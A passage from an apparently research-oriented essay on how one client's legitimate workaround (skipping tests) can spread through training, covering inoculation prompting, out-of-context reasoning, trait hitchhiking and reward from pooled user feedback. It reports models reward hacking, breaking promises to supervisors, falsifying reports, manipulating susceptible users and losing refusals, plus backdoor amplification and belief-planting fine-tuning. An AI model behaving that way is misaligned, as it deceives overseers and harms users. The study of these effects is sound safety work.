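One repair is to give the model examples of where the behaviour should be absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as French answers written in capitals. Its method, stratified inoculation prompting, sets aside a small share of examples that are certainly free of the unwanted trait and keeps the inoculation prompt on all the others. The clean examples instead get prompts that are neutral, state an unrelated fact, ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, or tell the model to disregard the inoculation prompt.

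Clean examples made up only 5% of the data, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them until they filled 25% of the training. In one version, 250 different clean examples filled 1,250 of 5,000 places. Across six combinations of models and traits, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than models trained with ordinary inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as using different clean examples for 25% or 50% of the data.

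When examples with the unwanted trait were mistakenly sorted into the clean set, the trait spread substantially more. Giving clean examples the inoculation prompt unnecessarily changed little, except that the prompt became a weaker trigger. A company labelling Client A's records would therefore do more harm by omitting the reason from a session in which the agent skipped the test suite than by adding it to one in which the agent ran the tests. If the company added too many reasons, Client A's agent would more often run tests that it could have skipped.

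After stratified inoculation, the exact inoculation prompt still works as a trigger. In the later *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed the English instruction from training. To prevent this, Africa and Holmes replaced the instruction with an invented token that no user can type. They gave the token its meaning by training it on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, while the model's weights stayed fixed. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the entire inoculation prompt and deleted the token before deployment. This reduced misaligned answers to at most 8% when a user typed the English instruction. For Qwen3.6-27B and reckless advice about extreme sports, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

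The task most similar to skipping a check gave mixed results. After training on code that hard-coded the expected test value, Qwen did the same in 29.7% of cases when asked to in English, compared with 75.6% after stratified inoculation. The figures were 10.4% and 80.9% for OLMo, but 73.7% and 80.1% for Gemma. The method failed on harassment and on sycophancy, where models kept agreeing with wrong answers without any trigger. The behaviour also remains in the weights, since the unwanted trait returned when Africa and Holmes restored the token.

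This could be useful for a workaround that some clients should have. A company could insert the token only into the sessions of clients whose release systems it had checked, so that nobody could trigger the skipping by writing something similar in a context file. It could also let a hospital's verified accounts receive blunt dosage answers without giving them to anyone who claims to be a doctor. No one has tested this approach on a legitimate exception.

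Consistency training takes the opposite approach and teaches the model to ignore the trigger. In work published as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam and Shah collected about 200 answers that inoculated models gave without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give those same answers with the prompt restored. In three open models trained on reckless sports advice, misalignment under the restored prompt fell from between 28.9% and 40.4% to near zero, and under rephrased and indirect versions of the prompt it fell to 3% or less. For comparison, further training on 200 ordinary instructions helped only partly.

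This would be the wrong fix for a legitimate workaround because it teaches the model to behave the same with or without the reason, so Client A's agent would go back to running the slow suite. It suits behaviour that no client should get, but even then it can make other behaviour worse. In the same research, training a model to stay calm after repeated rejection raised its compliance with harmful requests under attack from 49% to 87%.

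Smaller additions may also help. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), mixing self-report examples into inoculated training data reduced the transfer of misalignment to related prompts in GPT-4.1.

### Clients that resemble Client A

Suppose that, in the pool of 1,000 clients, the company writes the reason into every session from the 50 clients whose release systems run the tests. Another 150 clients also mention a release system in their context files, but theirs only publishes the finished software, and agents at those clients have always run the tests.

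A model that interprets the reason correctly skips the tests only at the 50 clients where it applies. A model that ties the skipping to the mention of a release system skips them 25% of the time when a client mentions one, which is the average across those 200 clients. Over the next million sessions, it skips the tests in 37,500 sessions at the 150 clients where nothing else will run them. That is fewer than the 47,500 unprotected skips when no reasons were recorded, but they are concentrated at clients that resemble Client A. None occur at the 800 clients that never mention a release system, and a release test built from ordinary coding tasks would not detect any.

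Training should push a capable model to make the distinction, because the sentences differ in meaning and a model that confuses them is penalised on the 150 clients' records. Most of the experiments that produced wide triggers lacked this contrast, but it occurs naturally in a pool like this one. The company could strengthen it by repeating the sessions in which a release system exists and the agent still runs the tests, much as Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated their clean examples. That protects clients whose wording resembles something already in the pool. It would not protect a new client with an unusual release process described in terms that the model has seen only in Client A's records.

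## Lessons learned from written statements

The experiments described so far trained models on examples of behaviour, some with a reason attached. A deployment lesson can also enter training as a written statement. Agents write notes when they finish a session, staff summarise what went wrong last month, and a client's policy file may contain the line "Client A does not need the test run". That line makes a claim about Client A but gives no example of anyone skipping a test. A model trained on it may learn the claim without ever acting on it, skip the test run only for Client A, or start skipping tests elsewhere.

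### Knowing a sentence and acting on it

If the line about Client A is in the prompt, the model only has to read it and comply. If the line was in the training data and a user types the first half, the model may complete it from memory, as it might finish a proverb. In out-of-context learning, the model goes further and acts on the line without seeing any of it in the prompt. Given an ordinary coding task from Client A and no mention of testing, it leaves the tests alone because of a statement in its training data.

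Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this ability in *Taken out of context* and called it out-of-context reasoning. They define it as a training document influencing a model's answer to a prompt that has no obvious connection with the document. They also wanted the model to do this without written reasoning, because a human overseer could read the document if the model recited it before answering.

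### Chatbots that a model had only read about

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives the international calling code of any country it is asked about. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on the descriptions alone. Then they told the model that Pangolin had received a particular question and checked whether it answered in German.

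After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved like the chatbot described at most 6% of the time, against 2% for the untrained model, a difference Berglund and colleagues attributed to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, accuracy rose to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots doing what their own descriptions said raised it to about 37%. A model trained with those examples but without the paraphrases did no better than the untrained model.

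Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. The best version of GPT-3 always produced the fixed sentence that one chatbot was supposed to repeat and gave the right calling code 60% of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. In a harder version of the experiment, with a differently worded prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German. Whether a model acts on a statement can therefore depend on prompt details unrelated to the statement.

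For a company, the result with paraphrases matters most. A single policy line may have little effect, however often it recurs in the data. But agents that summarise every session at Client A will state the same lesson in hundreds of different ways without anyone planning it. The notes also do not have to make up most of the data. When Berglund and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training set, accuracy fell only modestly.

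Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but larger models were better at acting on them. So a company that asks its model whether Client A needs the tests to be run, and gets the right answer, has learned very little about whether the model will run them.

### How a statement can help RL find a shortcut

Berglund and colleagues also combined written statements with RL. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the chatbot descriptions, and a control copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both copies then wrote film reviews as Pangolin, for a reward of

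R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where y is the review, the sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, and the second term adds 10 points if the review is in German. The prompt was in English and never mentioned German. The control copy wrote more and more cheerful reviews and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The copy that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

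The descriptions gave the model a reason to try German, which RL could then reinforce. Likewise, a note saying that tests are sometimes unnecessary could lead an agent to skip them occasionally, and RL could then reinforce that workaround.

Notes from many clients will also contradict one another. In another experiment, two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also contained a description without a source, which agreed with one of the two. When one source matched the unsourced description for 75% of those 40, the model gave that source's version for 92% of the other 20 chatbots. When the two sources were equally reliable, it gave each one's version about half the time. This experiment tested only recall, but it suggests that a model could learn whose notes to rely on if other records confirm them.

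### A fact that no document states

In these experiments, at least one document stated the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a case where no document did. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained some random error, so no single example revealed the hidden city. After about 25,000 examples covering five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time. When choosing the local food from a list of dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

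The model had worked this out during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt and didn't allow written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. A second task required combining even more evidence. The model saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 trained GPT-3.5 models by comparing the probabilities that they gave to each bias.

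This suggests that a model might recover the lost reason at Client A even if no record mentions the release system. Hundreds of sessions might still contain traces of it, such as a programmer's remark that the nightly run caught a bug. A model that can infer Paris from distances might infer the release system from such remarks and learn the conditional behaviour instead of an average. It could not infer a reason that only a developer knows and no session reflects.

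The inference also worked much better when the hidden fact had a name. In one task, the model saw the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions and seldom identified the pair, although it did better than chance. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make this kind of inference in realistic, safety-relevant settings. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so that judgement may not hold for today's models.

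### Two copies that learned opposite facts

The strongest recent evidence that trained-in statements change behaviour comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied whose wishes a model follows when they conflict. They compared the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work in training) with the model's users and OpenAI's leadership, and used a fictional European Union law as a control.

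To teach a model what each of these wants, they used synthetic document fine-tuning, which works as follows.

1. The researchers describe a world in which the chosen statement is true, for instance that the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python to another.
2. A language model extracts the individual facts from the description.
3. The same model expands the facts into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
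4. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict this text, just as in its original training on documents.

The documents described what the grader or the leadership wanted and never how an AI model behaved, so the target model had no behaviour to imitate. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had similarly taught a model what its reward process preferred, and that model also changed its behaviour to match.

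Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader (G) prefers some feature f and that another authority (D) prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of outputs that show f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A model that ignores both parties writes the same way in both copies, and the gap is 0. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1. Højmark and colleagues trained the statements into the models because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in its prompt or suspect it was being tested. They searched the trained copies' outputs for signs of doubt about the new beliefs and found no clear case.

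The experiment applied the method to four checkpoints from the RL run of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, none of which had received safety training. On coding style, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth is a finding about RL, but the same experiment shows how strongly written statements can influence a model.

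The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which a coding agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and it broke the promise 87% of the time. The other copy had learned the reverse and broke it 9% of the time. At the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

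Percentage points understate differences near 0% or 100%, so for the style results Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. On that scale the gap in promise-breaking is about 4.2 at the late checkpoint and 0.7 at the early one.

Each copy had read roughly equal amounts of text about the leadership's wishes and the grader's, yet the late checkpoint still followed the grader. The effect of a statement therefore depends on how much the model already cares about the party it describes. To test this, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-120b to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and each copy followed the party it was trained to please on short Python tasks. They also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained by RL until it cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, this version's average gap in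 the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The wording of a company's notes may affect how a model acts on them. "Client A does not need the test run" describes a client's wishes, and a model that mainly tries to please clients would act on it. A model that has had a lot of RL might act more readily on "Reviewers accept changes from Client A without tests", because it describes what earns approval, and perhaps would do so at other clients too.

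The evidence is limited to one RL run on short tasks, and each reported rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy, although five repeats of one setting on a smaller model agreed to within 6 points. In more complex settings, the models often failed to recall what they had learned, so a lack of effect there would be hard to interpret. The documents also had a side effect at the early checkpoint, where both copies broke the promise less often than the original model, probably because so much text about honesty had made honesty more prominent. A large collection of notes about testing might similarly make a model run more tests everywhere, whatever the notes say about Client A.

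### The same lesson in an agent's memory

A model that reads its notes from an external memory can also apply a lesson too widely. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a set of past actions with the feedback they had received, then a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did whatever had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did so in any case.

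In one example, a service agent whose memory linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for one. In another, a medical agent whose past reassurance had succeeded advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The records were in each agent's prompt, but whatever had justified the earlier refunds or reassurance no longer affected what the agent did.

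Such a change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and tested it after every ten. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

In a separate experiment, an agent's memory changed its behaviour on a subject the memory wasn't about. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and draw its own strategies from them. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Most of the requests it no longer refused still failed, but the loss of caution is large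 for advice that came from fixing bugs.

Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience. A simpler explanation may be that a long block of coding advice makes a harmful request look like routine work. A comparison with equally long but unrelated advice would help distinguish these explanations. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself helped only partly. The refusal rate rose to 66.9%, and in the cases about past feedback the average rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

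Notes in a memory are therefore no safer in use than lessons trained into a model's weights, but they are easier to trace and remove. Shao and colleagues could find the refund that set off the collapse, and the shortcuts never appeared without the memory. Training the weights gave them neither advantage. They also found that models became gradually less safe over 200 steps of training themselves on coding problems of their own making, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers in one such model only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

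### When a statement stays with its client

These experiments offer indirect evidence about when a model applies a statement only to the person or thing it names. None of them trained a model on notes about one client and then counted the tests it skipped for other clients.

Models can attach facts to arbitrary names quite well. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 19 arithmetic functions at once, each with a random six-letter name. To check that the model had tied each definition to its name, they compared its answers for the right name with its answers for the others. For most of the simple functions, the answers were clearly better with the right name. The late o3 checkpoint likewise kept the grader's wishes separate from the leadership's when it had learned that they were opposed.

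In both experiments the training data covered several names with different facts, which gave the model a reason to pay attention to the name. A sentence about Client A alone teaches the model what follows "Client A" but nothing about Client B. When Højmark and colleagues taught their models about one authority at a time in early experiments, the models' behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style.

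The model still attributed the rule to the right authority, but it also treated the rule as mattering to someone else, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. They suspect their training method exaggerated the effect, but the same inference can also be reasonable. A model trained on a note that one bank doesn't need the test run might infer that other banks don't either. Teaching the model opposite facts about two authorities removed the ambiguity, and a company could do the same by training on notes about clients that do need the test run alongside notes about those that don't.

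Labeling the documents also helps, up to a point. An earlier version of synthetic document fine-tuning placed a tag before every document so that the model would bring up the new facts less often in unrelated conversations. Højmark and colleagues wanted the facts to surface everywhere, so they dropped the tag, which partly suppressed the facts when it was absent from the prompt. A company with notes about Client A would want that suppression, but it can't count on a tag to keep the notes from affecting other work, because a session number did little to confine the bad financial advice in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

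RL can weaken the link between a behavior and one chatbot's name. After Berglund and colleagues rewarded German under Pangolin's name, they tested the model as two other chatbots from the descriptions, Barracuda, which was supposed to speak French, and Narwhal, which was supposed to speak Spanish. RL had used neither name. Both spoke more German than before, but the increase was at most a tenth of Pangolin's. Narwhal's Spanish also rose, from 0.01% to 0.15% of answers. These changes resemble three of the four lessons a model could learn from Client A's records. The model mostly learned to speak German as Pangolin, learned a little to speak German under any name, and perhaps learned very slightly to speak whatever language its description called for.

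A model can also fail to apply a statement about a client because it does not recognise that it is working for that client. Berglund and colleagues tested this kind of recognition with a chatbot made by a fictitious company. One training document linked the company to the chatbot and another linked the chatbot to a behaviour, but the prompt named only the company. The best model combined the two facts only 9% of the time. If the notes refer to "Client A" but the prompts contain only the names of its code repositories, a model may know the exception and never apply it. Newer models are probably much better at this, since larger models did better even among the old ones tested.

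Even a model that skips the tests only at Client A has learned which client the workaround applies to, but not the circumstances that justify it. If the notes also mentioned the release system, the model could rightly skip the tests at another client with the same kind of system, and it would have reason to run them at Client A once the system was gone.

Questions that check what a model has absorbed from such notes need careful wording. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a sentence of the form "a is b" doesn't become more likely to say that b is a. A model that has learned "Client A does not need the test run" might therefore leave Client A off the list when someone asks which clients don't need it, so an auditor would do better to ask about each client by name.

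## What reward favours when many clients' data is pooled

In the pool of 1,000 clients, the model trained by imitation skipped the tests 5% of the time, the same rate as in its records. Reinforcement learning can raise that rate a little with each update until it is far above 5%, even if the people who designed the reward never thought about skipped tests.

### How a trait grows when nobody rewards it

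*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this growth with an equation from evolutionary biology. In the paper, a trait is any property that someone can score in a prompt and the model's output. For skipped tests, the score s is 1 if the agent skipped them and 0 if it ran them. The trait level T is the average score over everything the model might produce, which here is the skip rate. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of a particular output. The change in T follows in four steps.

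1. The new trait level is the average of s under the new probabilities. Each new probability is ω times the old one, so the new level is E[ωs], where E means the average under the old probabilities.
2. The change is therefore ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s].
3. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the update, so the average of ω is 1, and E[s] equals E[ω]·E[s].
4. Substituting this gives ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s.

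This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. The full version has a second term for traits whose score can change during the update, such as the strength of a feature inside the network. Whether the model skipped the test suite in a given run doesn't change with the update, so here the term is zero.

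The reward is not a term in the equation. It acts only through ω, by making some outputs more likely. Any trait those outputs share also becomes more common, an effect Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking. They compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. He selected for tameness alone, and within a few generations had foxes with floppy ears and curled tails.

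Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs skip the tests and that one update multiplies the probability of each by 1.2. The covariance is 0.05 × 1.2 − 0.05 = 0.01, so the skip rate rises to 6%, and the odds of skipping grow by a factor of about 1.21. If every later update multiplies the odds by that factor, the rate is 12% after five updates and 27% after ten, and it passes 50% at the sixteenth. For a company that ships a new version every five hours, sixteen updates take a little over three days.

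A factor of 1.2 is large for a noisy signal from real users. With a factor of 1.01, the rate would need about 280 updates to pass half, or roughly two months at the same pace. Constant growth is also my assumption, not a result of the equation. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after the update, so the equation can explain a change but can't predict one, as Soubki and colleagues point out. Growth would slow if users began to notice broken code.

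For a trait that is either present or absent, the equation can also be written ΔT = T(1 − T)(ω_skip − ω_run), where ω_skip is the average factor for outputs that skip the tests and ω_run is the average for those that run them. If T is zero, it stays zero however much reward skipping would earn, so even a small rate left behind by imitation or a stray note can matter a lot. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a behaviour that models showed at most 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Ordinary RL raised this to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the behaviour happened to earn reward.

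### Following hints that are always wrong

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model. The model answered four-option arithmetic questions. Except in a control run, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a point for the correct answer and nothing for agreeing with the user.

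The researchers then measured how much a user's wrong suggestion influenced the model's answers. They asked the model each of 512 fixed questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time. The score is how often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores the suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

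After 100 updates, the models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and control runs, the effect ended near zero. The sum of the covariances from each update was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The split probably reflects how often the suggestions were right. The model had at most 16 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for arithmetic, and guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying suggestions that are right half the time doubles that score, but copying suggestions that are right 25% of the time is no better than guessing.

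The reliability of the suggestions plays the same part here as Client A's release system. It made copying sensible in training, but no prompt mentioned it. The model learned to copy unconditionally and kept copying when the suggestions were no longer reliable.

Still, copying produced many of the correct answers that earned the reward in this experiment, whereas a fox's floppy ears did nothing to make it tame. Soubki and colleagues define hitchhiking broadly enough to cover both, since the reward didn't target copying itself. A skipped test suite is more like the copied hint, because skipping itself shortens the programmer's wait. Their simulation gives a purer example. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each answer, and the trait merely tended to occur in the better answers. The trait still became more common, and it declined when they made it occur more often in the worse answers.

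They also followed 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while RL taught it school maths. Features that were more active in correct answers before training generally grew, and those more active in wrong answers generally shrank. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. If larger models behave similarly, a side effect could be well established before the model has finished learning the intended task.

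### Composer's broken tool calls

The same process occurred in a product when Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to exploit two flaws. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded any session in which Composer issued an invalid call, so those sessions went unscored. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to issue an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task.

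If a success scores +1 and a failure scores −1, attempting a task that Composer completes 30% of the time scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not directly discourage broken calls. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls gained some of the probability that failed attempts lost. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as failures.

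The other flaw led Composer to overuse a good habit. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function set no point at which asking more questions stopped being advantageous. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had stepped in, but Cursor's staff saw the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward.

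Asking questions was right when a request was ambiguous, but the pooled reward taught Composer to ask them for other requests too. This is the closest published case to the spread of a legitimate workaround, although an ambiguity in the request, rather than a fact about one client, justified the questions. Composer learned this even though any ambiguity was visible in its prompt.

### ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal

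OpenAI had a similar problem a year earlier with a much broader product. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

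Each thumbs-up accurately recorded how one person felt about one answer. Because many users like agreement, the pooled ratings favoured agreeing with everybody, including people whom agreement could hurt. OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent this. The offline evaluations looked good, and the people who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead.

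The case is limited evidence about the effect of ratings, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI didn't publish results for the same update without the ratings. OpenAI's explanation does fit the Price equation. On that account, the main reward had kept ω for flattering answers below or near 1, and a modest extra reward for agreeableness raised it above 1.

### Whether users punish a bad workaround

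Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users also makes reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it must be getting better.

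The argument depends mostly on that condition, and neither incident shows users enforcing it. Monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor found the broken calls. But they are right that feedback can punish a workaround as well as reward it, and which happens depends on whether the harm reaches the user before the company records the reward.

Suppose that skipping the tests raises reward by 0.04 points on average by shortening the wait. Without tests, a change breaks something in 10% of sessions, and a break lowers reward by a full point if the user notices it in time. Skipping then raises average reward as long as users notice fewer than 40% of the breaks. Now suppose that half the sessions in the pool come from clients whose release systems catch the breaks, so that skipping carries no penalty there, and that the model can't tell the two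 kinds of client apart. Skipping now raises average reward until users at the other clients notice 80% of their breaks, because the average penalty across the pool is half the penalty at those clients.

Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that shows up the following week can't affect the reward. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, with users judging the complete result instead of a single edit. That feedback would be rarer but should catch more of these bugs. It would still miss a skipped backup that nobody needs until a disk fails a year later.

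### Manipulating only the users who fall for it

A model trained on reward from many users can learn to treat some of them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by RL on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. The models reliably learned to manipulate. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others properly.

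In the terms of the Client A example, this behaviour stayed conditional, because manipulation earned good ratings only from susceptible users and the models could recognise those users from the conversations. This gives some hope that RL can teach an agent to skip tests only where skipping is safe, but Williams and colleagues' models conditioned on whatever predicted a good rating. A coding agent trained in the same way might learn to skip tests for clients who don't check, and those are not the same clients as the ones with a release system. The behaviour was also harder to detect than a general habit would have been, because the susceptible 2% of users hardly affected the averages.

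### Whether variety washes a local habit out

Pooling data from many clients would seem to reduce the number of local tricks a model learns, and the more varied the clients, the fewer tricks should survive. If a trick earns reward at one client and nothing at 999 others, its average advantage across all of them is a thousandth of its advantage at that one client. At clients where the trick does harm, its reward is negative, which lowers the average further.

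Averaging over many clients' data weakens tricks that work only in one place, but it helps any strategy that earns a little reward everywhere, because every client's sessions push the model towards it. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical model of this competition between strategies, uses reward-seeking as its main example. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about what will score well and acts on that, whereas a model without the habit learns how to do each task.

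*Physics of RL* sorts every output by whether the model reasons about reward. For each training environment, it tracks how often the model does so and how well it scores with and without such reasoning. Each approach improves with practice and becomes more frequent when it earns more reward than the other. Training in one environment also carries over to similar ones. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which one becomes dominant before the other catches up.

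In a single environment, reward-seeking can start with a higher score than the direct skill and keep its lead because the direct skill improves slowly. It can also start level and improve faster. Adding environments strengthens whichever approach transfers better. In the essay's simulations, training still favoured reward-seeking when the environments differed from one another, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills.

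As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a model reasons about reward in 0.1% of its outputs, and that each client's training raises the log-odds of this by 0.5 before the direct skill catches up. With one client, the rate ends below 0.2%. If a tenth of each client's increase carries over to every other client and the direct skills don't carry over at all, the rate reaches about 2% with 50 clients and 97% with 200. The sharp rise depends on that assumption about direct skills.

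That dependence is the weak point, and the essay concedes that several of its assumptions are probably unrealistic, including the one that practice at one approach never helps the other. One commenter suggested that if reward-seeking relies on direct skill in every environment, a model has little reason to learn both. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful everywhere, and nobody minds a model learning it. Running the tests is a habit that generalises too, and varied clients would favour it as long as their feedback showed that it was worth the wait.

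Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), co-authored with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, even when total computing power stays the same. One plausible reason is that each task-specific skill gets less practice, while the general strategy gets practice in every environment.

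The evidence that real models follow this pattern is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader, as the theory suggests, but they studied a single training run and didn't vary its diversity. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Contrary to the toy model, Yudelson and Ivanov suspected that varied tasks had taught their models a collection of separate tricks. Nobody has yet trained the same model on few and on many clients and compared the results.

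### Bad examples from four domains

The variety of bad examples also affects what they imply about the assistant's character. A company might hope that small faults from different fields would dilute one another. Nadaf tested this on the model from the persona-removal experiments by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains instead of putting it all in one.

On the by-product account of emergent misalignment, spreading the data across several fields should dilute the effect. The inference account implies the opposite, because faults in four unrelated fields are stronger evidence of a bad character than the same number of faults in one.

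Nadaf found more broad misalignment with the four domains and tested two simpler explanations. Four separate small changes to the weights might add up, so Nadaf compared the result with a mechanical merge of such changes. Varied data of any kind might also change a model more, so the comparison included an equally varied mixture of harmless data. The effect was larger than both explanations could account for together.

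Some arithmetic shows why an inferring model would behave this way. Suppose that before training it assigns a 10% chance to being careless in any one field and a 1% chance to being careless in general. If forty faults then appear in testing alone, carelessness about testing is ten times as likely an explanation as general carelessness. If ten faults appear in each of four fields, the narrow explanation requires carelessness in all four, which has a chance of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, if they are independent. General carelessness is then a hundred times as likely.

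Pooling data from many clients may not dilute their local workarounds. Suppose one client's agent skips the tests, another's skips the backup and a third's skips a second person's approval, each for a good local reason. If the records leave out all three reasons, the pooled data shows an assistant that takes shortcuts wherever it works, and a model trained on it could learn that general habit. Training on the first client's data alone could have taught a narrower one, such as skipping tests.

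However, the experiment used deliberately bad advice, and tolerated workarounds are milder evidence. Nadaf also relied mainly on the probability the model assigned to bad answers compared with good ones, because its written answers showed only weak misalignment at this scale. A pool of real records would be mostly good work in every domain, unlike Nadaf's bad data.

### Clean data that strengthens a bad signal

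Good work from other clients doesn't necessarily weaken a bad signal. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some bad examples have little effect until clean ones are added.

In the experiment closest to a coding agent, Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work is scored, each with an inoculation prompt that asked for this. Some training sets also included clean examples, which were the untrained model's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Every training set had 970 examples. Trained only on the gaming examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% with the inoculation prompt and 4.5% with the ordinary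 prompt.

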